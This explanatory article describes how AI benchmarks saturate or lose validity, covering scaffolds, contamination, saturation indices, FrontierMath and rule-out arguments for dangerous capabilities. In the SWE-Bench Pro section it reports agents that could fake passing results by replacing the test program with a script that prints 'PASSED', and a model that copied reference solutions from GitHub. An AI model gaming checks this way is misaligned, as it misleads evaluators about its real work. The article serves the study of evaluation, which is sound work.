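# Why new AI benchmarks multiply when old ones saturate or stop tracking risk

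## What is a benchmark, and in what ways can it wear out?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, companies use them to choose a model, and policymakers use them when they write rules. Evaluators often group several benchmarks into an evaluation suite and report the results together.

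*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces benchmarking to the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which paid for much of the early AI research in the United States. Researchers had promised machine translation and object recognition within a few years and had not delivered. In the late 1980s DARPA therefore turned to concrete problems with public training data, and judged systems on data they had not seen. In 2012 a neural network beat its rivals by a wide margin on one such benchmark, the image classification test ImageNet, and set off what Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) calls a "deep learning revolution". Today researchers create and solve benchmarks for language models in quick succession. When one wears out, several replacements tend to appear, and their results often disagree.

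### The parts of a benchmark

Four parts of a benchmark affect the published score: the tasks, the scoring rule, the test protocol and the leaderboard. The protocol sets how evaluators run the test, including the wording of the prompts, the number of attempts and the tools the system may use. The leaderboard is the public ranking of the results.

The same model can get different scores on the same benchmark. In an invented benchmark of 100 school arithmetic problems, a model finds the right number on 80, but on six of those it writes "12 dollars" where the answer key has "12". An exact-match scoring rule gives it 74, and a more lenient rule gives it 80. If the protocol allows three attempts and counts any success, the lenient score might rise to 86. If the key is wrong for ten problems, and the model was marked wrong on all ten, removing them raises its lenient single-attempt score to 80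 out of 90, or 89%. A leaderboard that ranks developers by their best submission also favours those who submit often.

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools over several steps, for example by running code or sending email. It needs a scaffold (some researchers say "harness"), which is the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions during a test. The score therefore reflects both the model and the scaffold. In the arithmetic example, a scaffold with a calculator would raise the score without any change to the model.

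All of this has happened to SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark in which agents change the code of existing software projects and hidden tests check whether the changes are correct. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired or removed 480 of its 731 tasks. One task was to write a program that lists the applications on a Mac. The hidden test checked for the name "Sample", but the instruction didn't say to drop the ending ".app", so agents that reported "Sample.app" failed. No system had solved the task before, but all five systems in the comparison solved it once the instruction included the missing detail.

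The protocol mattered as much. With internet access, one leading model copied reference solutions word for word from the code-sharing site GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When the evaluators blocked the site, it still solved only 237 of them. Agents could also cheat the original grader, because it ran inside the environment they had just used. An agent could leave the code untouched, replace the Python program with a script that prints "PASSED", and receive full marks. Dan and colleagues now apply each agent's changes to a fresh copy of the project and grade them there.

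Researchers disagree about how much the scaffold matters. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, point to Claude Opus 4.5, which solved 45.9% of SWE-Bench Pro in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in its developer's own scaffold, Claude Code. In the standard scaffold, only 4.9 points separated the highest and lowest scores of the six leading models. Dan and colleagues tested three other models on the repaired tasks, each in three scaffolds. Two models' scores varied by only 0.9 and 1.7 points across scaffolds, while the third's varied by 7.5. Part of the disagreement probably arises because those first two models solved at least 95% of the tasks in every scaffold, which left little room for a better scaffold to improve their scores. When models have similar scores, even a modest scaffold effect can change their order. In the Center for AI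 Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, GPT-5.4 mini beat the smaller GPT-5.4 nano by 38.3% to 37.4% in one scaffold and lost by 50.7% to 52.1% in another, although chance alone could produce such small margins.

### Loss of resolution

A benchmark can fail in two ways. It can lose resolution, which means it no longer detects real differences between systems. It can also lose validity if its scores still change but no longer track the property people care about.

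A translation test with 50 sentences illustrates loss of resolution. If system A gets one sentence in 1,000 wrong and system B gets one in 200 wrong, both will most likely score 50 out of 50. But B makes five times as many errors, which a court that translates thousands of pages would notice.

Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the best systems score near its ceiling and it can no longer tell them apart. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) splits this definition into two conditions. The top scores must be so close together that chance could account for the differences, and they must be near the ceiling. If the scores bunch together far below the ceiling, at 30% for example, the benchmark has stagnated. Its tasks may be beyond all current models, or the test may be too noisy or too insensitive to separate them. A stagnated benchmark still has plenty of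 headroom, which is the distance between the best current score and the highest attainable score, while a saturated one has almost none.

Chance can produce larger differences between scores when a benchmark has fewer tasks. A score *s*, written as a fraction, on *n* independent tasks has a standard error of about √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*). The standard error of the difference between two independent scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. For scores of 90% and 94% on 100 tasks, this is 3.8 points. By the usual 95% criterion, the 4-point gap is too small to show that one system is better; it would have to be about 7.5 points. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

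Saturation also depends on which models are tested. On the repaired SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the tasks and Claude Fable 5.1 solves 99.1%, a difference that chance could easily explain. Claude Haiku 5.5, in a different scaffold, solves 87.2%, which is clearly lower, so the benchmark is still useful for choosing among cheaper systems. Akhtar and colleagues point out that a benchmark isn't necessarily saturated when models match human performance, because models at or above that level may still differ measurably.

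Some of the gap between a model's score and a benchmark's ceiling can come from the scaffold or the grader rather than the model. This happened with CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce the results of published papers using their code and data. According to its leaderboard page, *CORE-Bench Hard*, Claude Opus 4.5 did far better in a scaffold built on Claude Code than in the one the organisers had used, especially after they corrected some grading errors by hand. The organisers then declared the benchmark solved.

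### Loss of validity

Suppose a hospital group wants chatbots that give safe medical advice, and its benchmark awards a point whenever an answer tells the patient to see a doctor. Developers notice this, and over a year the best score climbs from 55% to 80%. The systems' scores are still well apart, with room left to improve. But the chatbots now send people with a mild cold to the doctor and still fail to tell a patient with chest pain to call an ambulance. The benchmark no longer measures safe advice, even though it still distinguishes between systems.

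Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers needed to test for traits, such as personality, that nobody can observe directly. Bean and colleagues describe a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand for some phenomenon. In GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the answer key. GSM8K has construct validity to the extent that scores on those problems reflect multi-step mathematical reasoning.

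Freiesleben and Zezulka treat validity as a property of the conclusion someone draws from a score. They write this as *M* ∧ *A* → *I*, meaning that a measurement *M* supports a conclusion *I* only together with assumptions *A*. Suppose a system labels 95% of a set of test photographs correctly. Concluding that it will do about as well on new photographs from the same source requires assuming that the test photographs played no part in its training, that they are independent draws from that source, and that there are enough of them. Concluding that the system is good at image classification in general also requires assuming that these photographs and labels represent the general task fairly, so the same score can support the first conclusion without supporting this one.

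Some benchmarks never measured what people thought they did. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) makes this objection to ImageNet and to GLUE, a collection of language tests. Researchers treated both as measures of general progress in understanding images or language, which no finite and specific dataset can be. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 53.4% of the articles gave evidence of their benchmark's construct validity. A benchmark that was unsuitable from the start has not worn out, though its users may discover the problem only after years of rising scores.

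A benchmark can wear out through contamination, which occurs when test items, or close variants of them, are in a model's training data. The model can then recall answers it could not have worked out, so its score overstates how well it would do on new problems. Cutting off internet access during the test does not solve this, since the model may have memorised the solutions during training. Contamination can also reduce the benchmark's resolution by pushing scores towards the ceiling.

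The more general mechanism is known as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. In a 1975 article on UK monetary policy, he wrote that an observed statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it to control something. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later supplied the familiar wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Others had similar ideas at the time, and versions of the closely related Campbell's law date from 1969.

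Goodhart's law explains loss of validity. Before anyone competed on the medical benchmark, chatbots that recommended seeing a doctor may well have been the more careful ones, but competition for the score broke that connection. Loss of resolution can come from honest progress alone. If every pupil in a class really learns the multiplication tables, a test of the tables stops separating them, even though nobody has gamed it. Pressure to score well can make models reach the maximum score sooner, but they would have reached it anyway.

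So a benchmark can suffer either failure without the other. The multiplication test remains valid after it saturates, and Akhtar and colleagues note that when a valid benchmark saturates, one can consider its task solved. A saturated test can still be useful. Dan and colleagues recommend theirs for checking new versions of agent products, since a failure on a task that all recent systems solve deserves a closer look. The medical benchmark lacks validity even though it isn't saturated. In practice the two failures also occur together, and saturation may reveal a validity problem. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found in *Life After Benchmark Saturation* that CORE-Bench's flaws became easier to study once agents scored near the top.

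### Capability, behaviour and safeguards

The right property to measure depends on the purpose of the test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, distinguishes several kinds of evaluation in its guide *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Capability evaluations measure what a model can do. Propensity evaluations measure how likely it is to behave in a certain way. Safeguard tests probe a system with hostile inputs to find weaknesses in its protections.

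Fraudulent email illustrates the difference. Evaluators can test whether a model can write a convincing fraudulent message, whether an agent with access to a mailbox would deceive someone without being told to, and whether a determined user can get past the model's refusal to help. A model may do badly on one of these tests and well on the others. The first is a dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model can do something that would make serious harm easier. Arguing from a low score that the model lacks the capability is called a rule-out. The third is a safeguard test, which often reports an attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that achieve the attacker's aim.

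Capability and propensity evaluations need different protocols. A capability evaluation that looks for the limit of what a model can do has to draw out the model's best performance, a process evaluators call elicitation. A propensity evaluation should resemble ordinary use. If evaluators leave the safeguards on during a capability test, they can't tell refusal from inability, and the score comes out too low. The Network therefore advises evaluators to record whether safeguards were on and to justify the choice.

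### When two results are comparable

Two results are directly comparable only if they use the same tasks, protocol and scoring rule and describe the same population of systems. A shared benchmark name guarantees none of this, as the two versions of SWE-Bench Pro show.

The Network says graders should apply the same criteria to every output, without exception. It is more flexible about how evaluators obtain those outputs. Identical prompts suit a comparison under identical conditions, but a prompt that works badly for one model is weak evidence of what that model could do. Evaluators who want each model's best performance may therefore vary the prompts, though it seems reasonable to ask that they give every model a similar amount of effort. Less visible settings also matter, and Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* lists, among others, the company through which evaluators access a model.

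Of the conditions a benchmark result depends on, people most easily forget which systems were compared. Fifth place among six systems is a different result from fifth place among fifty. A test can also reflect the systems used to build it. Dan and colleagues built a hard subset of 51 tasks from those that at least two of five model families had failed, so a score on it partly reflects those families' weaknesses. With agents, evaluators must also decide whether they are ranking models or complete systems.

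Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, measured how much this last choice matters on 22 agent benchmarks. They estimated reliability on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that a ranking would survive a change of test conditions. For fixed combinations of model and scaffold it lay between 0.935 and 0.994. For the underlying models it lay between 0.148 and 0.841. Their formula for models on a single benchmark shows why:

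reliability = *M* / (*M* + *T*/*t* + *S*/*s* + *E*/(*t* × *s*))

Here *M* is the variation among models that persists across conditions, *T* is the variation that arises because some models suit particular tasks, *S* is the equivalent for scaffolds, and *E* is the remaining noise. There are *t* tasks and *s* scaffolds. Adding tasks shrinks the terms that contain *t* but doesn't change *S*/*s*. Hardy and colleagues calculate that, with the few scaffolds in their data, even infinitely many similar tasks would raise reliability by at most 0.097.

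A field is fragmented when it has many tests of related properties whose results cannot be compared. A statistical method called linking can sometimes put scores from two tests on one scale if the tests have something in common, such as a group of systems that took both.

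## How quickly do benchmarks saturate, and which ones last?

Benchmarks were saturating quickly well before today's language models. According to a 2023 article by the company Contextual AI, GLUE, a collection of language tests released in 2018, saturated within a year, and SuperGLUE, which was meant to last longer, saturated even faster. Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* (2023) reported that the best accuracy on ImageNet, an image test, was 91% in 2021 and rose only 0.1 percentage points in 2022. But both sources used looser definitions of saturation. Contextual AI counted any benchmark on which systems had passed human performance, and Stanford HAI looked for small yearly gains.

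### The record up to 2022

Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, traced record scores over time on 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing. Their data came from Papers With Code, a website that collected published results. They kept only curves with at least five entries over at least a year, which left 1,079 curves from 654 benchmarks, and used a clustering algorithm to sort these by shape. In 460 curves (43%), the record rose steadily. In 378 (35%), it came close to its final level early and then barely moved. In the other 241 (22%), it stayed almost flat for a long time and then jumped.

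Not all of the 378 flat curves represent saturated benchmarks. Ott and colleagues rescaled every curve to run from 0 to 1, so a test where progress stopped at 60% looks the same as one where it stopped at 99%. They point out that a curve can also flatten because the technology has stalled or because researchers have lost interest. The 241 late jumps are also a reason not to dismiss a benchmark as soon as its scores stop rising.

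Neglect was more common than saturation. Only 51% of the 3,765 benchmarks had results from three or more dates. Among language datasets with first results in 2018, the most popular 22% appeared in as many papers as the other 78%. Ott and colleagues compared 20 popular datasets with 20 unpopular ones. The popular ones covered more kinds of task and more often came from a well-known company or university. Seven of the popular datasets had their own leaderboard, compared with none of the unpopular ones.

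Some of this neglect may only reflect missing data. From a sample of 365 papers, Ott and colleagues estimated that Papers With Code had captured only about a third of record results. The estimate is rough, because only 14 papers in the sample had set a record that the website lacked.

### An index of saturation

Akhtar and colleagues measured more directly whether benchmarks still separate the leading models. They began with 61 reports that major developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba, published between January 2022 and November 2025. The reports used 190 benchmarks, and the researchers kept those that appeared in at least five reports. They found two more candidates by searching highly cited papers. They then dropped benchmarks that involved images, had unclear scoring or lacked an up-to-date leaderboard, and added others, such as multilingual tests, to fill gaps.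 This left 60 benchmarks between 1 and 114 months old. Because of the five-report rule, the sample leans towards tests that developers kept using, so it can't show how long a typical new benchmark lasts.

For each benchmark, Akhtar and colleagues compared the gap between the best and the fifth-best model with the gap that chance could produce. The calculation has four steps:

1. Reduce the number of test items *n* to an effective size *m* = *n*^0.5.
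2. Calculate the standard error of the gap between the best score *s*₁ and the fifth-best score *s*₅: SE = √((*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)) / *m*).
3. Divide the gap by its standard error: *R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / SE.
4. Convert the result into an index between 0 and 1: *S* = exp(−*R*²).

If the two models have the same score, *R* is 0 and *S* is 1. As the gap between their scores grows relative to the noise, *S* falls towards 0. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high when the index is at least 0.7, and very high when it is at least 0.9.

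The second step is the usual standard error of a difference, with *m* in place of *n*. The benchmarks in the sample range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand. With the full *n*, the largest would have tiny standard errors and would rarely count as saturated. Akhtar and colleagues chose the exponent 0.5 as a compromise between using the full size and ignoring size. With this exponent, 400 items count as only 20 independent ones.

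Suppose the best model scores 0.92 and the fifth-best 0.90 on a test with 400 items. The effective size is 20, so the standard error is √((0.0736 + 0.0900) / 20), or about 0.090. *R* is then 0.02 / 0.090, or about 0.22, and *S* is exp(−0.049), or about 0.95. The table repeats the calculation for the same two scores with other sizes.

| Test items | Effective size | Standard error | *R* | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
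| 400 | 20 (exponent 0.5) | 0.090 | 0.22 | 0.95 |
| 400 | 400 (full size) | 0.020 | 0.99 | 0.38 |
| 10,000 | 100 (exponent 0.5) | 0.040 | 0.49 | 0.78 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 (full size) | 0.004 | 4.94 | below 0.001 |

Changing only the exponent moves the 400-item test from very high saturation to moderate. The exponent matters even more for the 10,000-item test. If the items are independent, a two-point gap is almost five standard errors by ordinary statistics, so the test clearly separates the two models, but with the reduced size it counts as highly saturated.

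### How many benchmarks are saturated?

Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, and 14 of those reached 0.9. This is why Akhtar and colleagues say that nearly half of the benchmarks are saturated.

The count depends heavily on the exponent. Using the full test size could only lower it from 29, because a larger exponent always lowers the index. Akhtar and colleagues sorted the benchmarks into five bins, from very low to very high saturation, and repeated this with other exponents. Only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same bin with the full test size, and 23.3% did with an exponent of 0, which ignores test size. Most of the others moved only to a neighbouring bin, and the order of the benchmarks changed little, with rank correlations of 0.92 and 0.88. The index is therefore more useful for ranking benchmarks by saturation than for counting how many are saturated.

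Some of the individual results change less than others when all of a test's questions count toward the index. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, for an index of 0.92. Counting all 500 problems lowers the index to 0.14, although the gap is still too small to rule out chance. LiveCodeBench, a programming test, has an index of 0.77 in the study, but its first and fifth models are 3.9 points apart on 1,000 items. That gap is nearly three ordinary standard errors, and the index falls below 0.001 when all the items count. The index for LiveBench, a general test whose makers regularly replace its questions, falls only from 0.99 to 0.70, because its top five models are about one point apart.

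LiveBench also shows that a benchmark can have a high index without high scores. The best models scored only about 79% on it, so Akhtar and colleagues describe it as stagnated. The formula uses the best observed score instead of a ceiling and has no term for the distance to 100%. The two-point gap from the example would give an index of 0.98 if the scores were 51% and 49%, because chance variation is largest in the middle of the scale. The 29 benchmarks therefore include some on which scores could still rise a lot.

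### Which properties help a benchmark last?

Akhtar and colleagues tested six hypotheses, expecting benchmarks to saturate faster if they had public test data, were only in English, contained machine-generated items, used closed answer formats such as multiple choice, were older and more popular, or built their items from templates.

The clearest results concerned age and test size. Larger tests had lower indices, even in a regression that included the other properties. But this effect is partly built in, because the formula for the index includes test size. In the example, going from 400 to 10,000 items lowers *S* from 0.95 to 0.78 without any change in the scores. Larger tests do have the advantage of detecting smaller differences. To find out whether models also take longer to reach the top of a larger test, it would be better to count the months until the best score passes some fixed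 level.

The evidence on age is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. Among benchmarks released within the previous 24 months, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those older than 60 months. The average index was 0.51 for the youngest group, 0.52 for the middle group and 0.60 for the oldest, and this trend wasn't statistically significant. Age was one of the two most consistent predictors in the regression, which explained about 88% of the variation. But a model with so many predictors can fit 60 benchmarks well without predicting new ones.

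Akhtar and colleagues measured each benchmark once, so they compared old benchmarks with new ones rather than following any benchmark as it aged. Tests from 2018 and 2024 differ in many ways besides age, including the models they were designed for. The figure for young benchmarks is therefore probably more informative than the trend. If more than two in five were saturated within two years, being new offers little protection. After accounting for age, the researchers found no detectable link between popularity and saturation.

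#### Private test data

Many benchmark makers keep their test items secret to prevent contamination. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference between public and private benchmarks and rejected the hypothesis that public ones saturate faster. But only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to show whether secrecy helps. About half of the 60 were saturated, so even if secrecy made no difference, there would be about a 1 in 16 chance that all four private ones were unsaturated. By this simple count, even if none of the four had saturated, the result would have missed the usual 5% threshold for significance.

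Keeping a benchmark's problems private can stop a model from memorising the answers, but it doesn't stop a better model from working them out. Tier 4, the hardest part of the research organisation Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, saturated even though its 48 problems are private. OpenAI, which paid for the benchmark, can see 28 of them and their solutions, while Epoch AI keeps the other 20 to itself. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it couldn't. The difference wasn't significant, but if leaked solutions had driven the score, one would expect the model to do better on the problems OpenAI could see.

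#### Format, language and authorship

The answer-format groups were closer in size, with 28 closed-ended and 31 open-ended benchmarks, and their saturation did not differ meaningfully. The 14 templated benchmarks did not differ significantly from the other 46 either. English-only benchmarks were saturated more often than multilingual ones, but they were also older, at 48.9 months on average against 32.9. Age also complicates the finding that benchmarks with known faults, such as wrong answer keys or contamination, were more saturated. They were about 20 months older than the rest, which gave models more time to saturate them and researchers more time to find the faults.

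Expert authorship was the most promising property. Expert-written benchmarks were less saturated than others of similar age, and Akhtar and colleagues name two, ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard, that had remained unsaturated despite long exposure. ARC-AGI, a series of abstract reasoning puzzles, has since lost much of its headroom. The results accompanying OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, show five models scoring between 97.5% and 98.5% on the first version and between 89.2% and 95.0% on the second. Expert authorship may have delayed saturation for these tests, but a list of unsaturated benchmarks can go out of date within a year.

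Akhtar and colleagues also recommend refreshing test items regularly. Their results suggest that this isn't enough by itself, since LiveBench and LiveCodeBench add new items and still had high indices. New questions prevent memorisation, but if they are about as hard as the old ones, equally good models will still get similar scores.

### Scores from 2021 to September 2026

Developers eventually stop reporting a saturated benchmark. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, was a standard measure of language models for years. Agarwal and Jain (2026), in *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*, looked for MMLU scores for four leading models (GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max) and found none. The best Indian model, Sarvam-105B, scored 90.6% on MMLU. MMLU-Pro, a harder successor, is now nearing saturation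 too, with Claude Opus 5 scoring 91.6%.

Scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, have risen in the same way. The best model in the original 2023 paper scored 38.8%. In September 2026 OpenAI listed six models from three companies, all scoring between 92.6% and 96.0%. The top five give an index of about 0.9 under Akhtar and colleagues' formula.

The table compares these scores with those for FrontierMath Tier 4 and Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 very difficult questions. The earliest Tier 4 score comes from *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025).

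| Benchmark | Date | Model | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 2021 | GPT-2 | 6.9% | Akhtar and colleagues |
| MATH-500 | 2025 | o3 | 99.2% | Akhtar and colleagues |
| MMLU | August 2026 | Sarvam-105B | 90.6% | Agarwal and Jain |
| MMLU-Pro | August 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 91.6% | Agarwal and Jain |
| GPQA Diamond | November 2023 | GPT-4 | 38.8% | Akhtar and colleagues |
| GPQA Diamond | 2025 | Grok 4 | 87.7% | Akhtar and colleagues |
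| GPQA Diamond | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 96.0% | OpenAI |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.0% | OpenAI |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, original | July 2025 | o4-mini | 6.3% | Wolf |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, original | before June 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | Epoch AI |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, corrected | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | OpenAI |

Humanity's Last Exam has the most headroom left. Akhtar and colleagues gave it an index of only 0.22, and it still separates some leading models. Claude Fable 5.1 leads GPT-6 Astra by 7.8 points, far more than chance would produce on 2,500 questions. But the top three scores, all from Anthropic's models, are within 1.4 points of one another, a difference that chance could explain.

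#### FrontierMath Tier 4

FrontierMath Tier 4 saturated quickly for a test designed to resist AI. According to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, Epoch AI published the first three tiers in November 2024, when older mathematics tests could barely separate the leading models. Those models solved less than 2% of the new problems. As scores rose, Epoch AI added Tier 4, a set of 50 problems written mostly by professors and postdoctoral researchers. Each of them turned several weeks of research into a question whose answer a computer can check.

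When Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. Models had solved three problems between them, relying on correct assumptions that they hadn't properly justified. Epoch AI wrote then that some of the problems might resist AI for decades. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* records a later score of 13% for GPT-5 Pro, and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38%. In September 2026, fourteen months after the launch, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and solved the last problem that no earlier model had solved. Jay Pantone, who wrote that problem, said that previous models had looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas Astra's solution was close to Pantone's own.

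These scores come from different versions of the test. The changelog in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* shows that in November 2025 Epoch AI gave models ten times as many tokens, the units of text they read and write, because they kept running out. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that in June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed another 7.

The corrections can explain only a small part of the rise. Suppose all 19 faulty problems were among the 48 private ones and no model could have scored on any of them. Then o4-mini would have solved 3 of the 29 sound problems, or about 10%, and GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% would become at most 62%. The larger token budget is harder to discount, since nobody has rerun the mid-2025 models under every later set of conditions. Even so, most of the climb from 6.3% to 97.6% must reflect better models or more computation at test time.

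Epoch AI declared Tier 4 saturated because every problem had been solved by at least one model. But the saturation index of Akhtar and colleagues is only about 0.18 on the 41 private problems that remain, where the five models for which OpenAI lists scores range from 73.2% to 97.6%. Both results are reasonable, because Tier 4 has almost no room left to measure further progress by the best model but can still distinguish that model from weaker ones. An index based on the spread of the top five scores will miss this kind of saturation whenever one model scores well above the rest.

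A claim of saturation can also depend on the scaffold. OpenAI says that Astra saturates ARC-AGI-3, an interactive successor to the earlier puzzles, with a score of 99.9%, but it used its own scaffold, which changes two settings. Buntz (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* that Astra scored 62.7% with the benchmark's standard scaffold. That is still about twice the 30.2% that Agarwal and Jain had recorded as the best score a month earlier.

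### When does saturation mean that a task is solved?

A valid benchmark may saturate because its task is solved, especially if the task is clearly defined. If a company wants software that sorts invoices by supplier, and several systems correctly sort every invoice in a large, representative test, the company can stop testing and pick the cheapest. It doesn't need a harder test because it has no harder task for the software to do.

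That inference fails if the high scores don't carry over to new items. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks, GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. OpenAI was concerned that exposure to older vulnerabilities might have affected the result, so it built another version from vulnerabilities of the previous three months. Astra scored 39.0% on that version, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. The newer vulnerabilities may also be harder to exploit, so exposure may not explain the whole drop, but in either case the perfect score didn't mean that Astra could exploit every vulnerability of this kind.

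The inference also fails when people treat a narrow test as a measure of general reasoning. The Indian model Sarvam-105B scored 98.6% on MATH-500, within a point of o3's 99.2%. On Humanity's Last Exam with tools, Agarwal and Jain list it at 11.2%, against 64.7% for Claude Opus 5. The MATH-500 result may well be a fair measure of competition mathematics, but it is little evidence of how the models compare on harder questions.

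Tier 4 is a similar case, because its problems have known answers that a program can check, and models can now find nearly all of them. Open research problems have no known answer, and mathematicians usually want a proof. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a benchmark of 68 such problems, all posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and unsolved as of August 2026. Models must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, on a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two, or 3%. Across additional attempts, many with larger budgets, it solved five, so the low score partly reflects the spending limit. The other four models in the first round all scored 0%, so the new benchmark didn't separate them either.

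## Why do evaluations stop showing how dangerous a model is?

Developers often argue that a model is safe to release because it fails at tasks that are easier than causing the harm they fear. Once better models pass those tasks, this argument no longer works. An evaluation can also stop tracking danger while its scores are still far below the maximum, for example when a safety score mainly reflects a model's general ability.

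### The logic of rule-out

Suppose a government fears that a model could break into a hospital's network and stay there unnoticed for weeks. Evaluators can't safely test this on a real hospital, so they give the model 20 small programs, each with one planted security flaw. A model capable of the break-in should find most of these flaws, so evaluators can rule out the break-in with some confidence if the model finds none. But a model that finds all 20 may still be incapable of the break-in, because it might lose track of its plan after a day or set off an alarm.

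How much the result says depends on how often models without the dangerous capability pass anyway. Suppose the evaluators start with a 20% probability that a model has the capability, and that a model with it would pass the test 95% of the time. Bayes' rule then gives these new estimates:

| Chance that a model without the capability passes | Estimate after a fail | Estimate after a pass |
|---|---|---|
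| 10% | 1% | 70% |
| 90% | 11% | 21% |

In the first row, a fail is reassuring and a pass is a serious warning. In the second row, models in general have become good at finding planted flaws, so a pass raises the estimate only from 20% to 21%. A fail would still be mildly reassuring, but few models fail now.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety report published with the model in February 2026, says that nobody knows what score should count as a pass on one of its biology tests. SecureBio wrote the questions, which are about unusual ways to engineer harmless organisms, as a weak proxy for developing new biological weapons. Anthropic expects that a model that does badly on them couldn't help develop such weapons. Biologists with PhDs scored 14% on a subset of the questions. Opus 4.6 scored 60.3%, up from 52.4% for its predecessor, but Anthropic doesn't treat the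 test as strong evidence in either direction.

Ruling out a dangerous capability requires measuring the model's best performance, so Anthropic also tests versions without safety training and counts the highest score any version reaches. But the result still depends on the scaffold. In one test, models rewrite machine-learning code to make it run faster, and Anthropic equates a 300-fold speed-up with 40 hours of expert work. Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold speed-up in an experimental scaffold, more than twice its result in the standard one. The standard result was therefore below 214-fold, and evaluators who used only that scaffold would have wrongly placed the model below the 300-fold threshold.

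### The judgement on Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties a model's safeguards to capability thresholds. When the company released Opus 4.6, one threshold was the ability to do all the work of a junior remote researcher at the company. If a model scored below set levels on automated research tasks, Anthropic could directly rule out that ability. Opus 4.6 roughly reached those levels and saturated most of the tests, so Anthropic stopped relying on them to rule it out and said it would probably discontinue them.

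Anthropic came to base its judgement mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. It asked whether, with three months of improvements to scaffolds and tools, the model was more likely than not to become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do the job. Several of the last five had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five to clarify their views, and its final count of "yes" answers was 0 out of 16.

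This is weak evidence for a rule-out. Following up with the five could only lower the number of positive answers. Even for a random sample, 0 out of 16 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with up to 17% of all staff holding the opposite view. The respondents also worked for Anthropic, whose model they were judging, and the company had not decided in advance how many positive answers would change the outcome. Although the respondents had similar jobs, their estimates of how much the model raised their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%.

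The survey did cover long, loosely specified projects, which the automated tests missed. Staff who had used the model on such projects reported that it struggled to manage a week of ordinary ambiguous work or to weigh the organisation's priorities. Anthropic argues that measuring effects on real research may be more accurate than using a fixed set of tasks. It still called its conclusion that the model had not crossed the threshold more tenuous than for any earlier model, and thought a model would very likely cross it soon.

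#### Cyber and biology tests

Anthropic also reported that Opus 4.6 had saturated all of its cyber evaluations. The model solved nearly 100% of Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, when given 30 attempts at each. It scored 66% with one attempt per task on CyberGym, which uses known flaws in real software. That score left room for improvement, but internal testers had seen the model do things that neither benchmark measured, including some they had expected only from later models. Anthropic concluded that the benchmarks could no longer track progress and gave priority to harder ones. It had also built several new tests of the model's safeguards because the older ones were nearing saturation.

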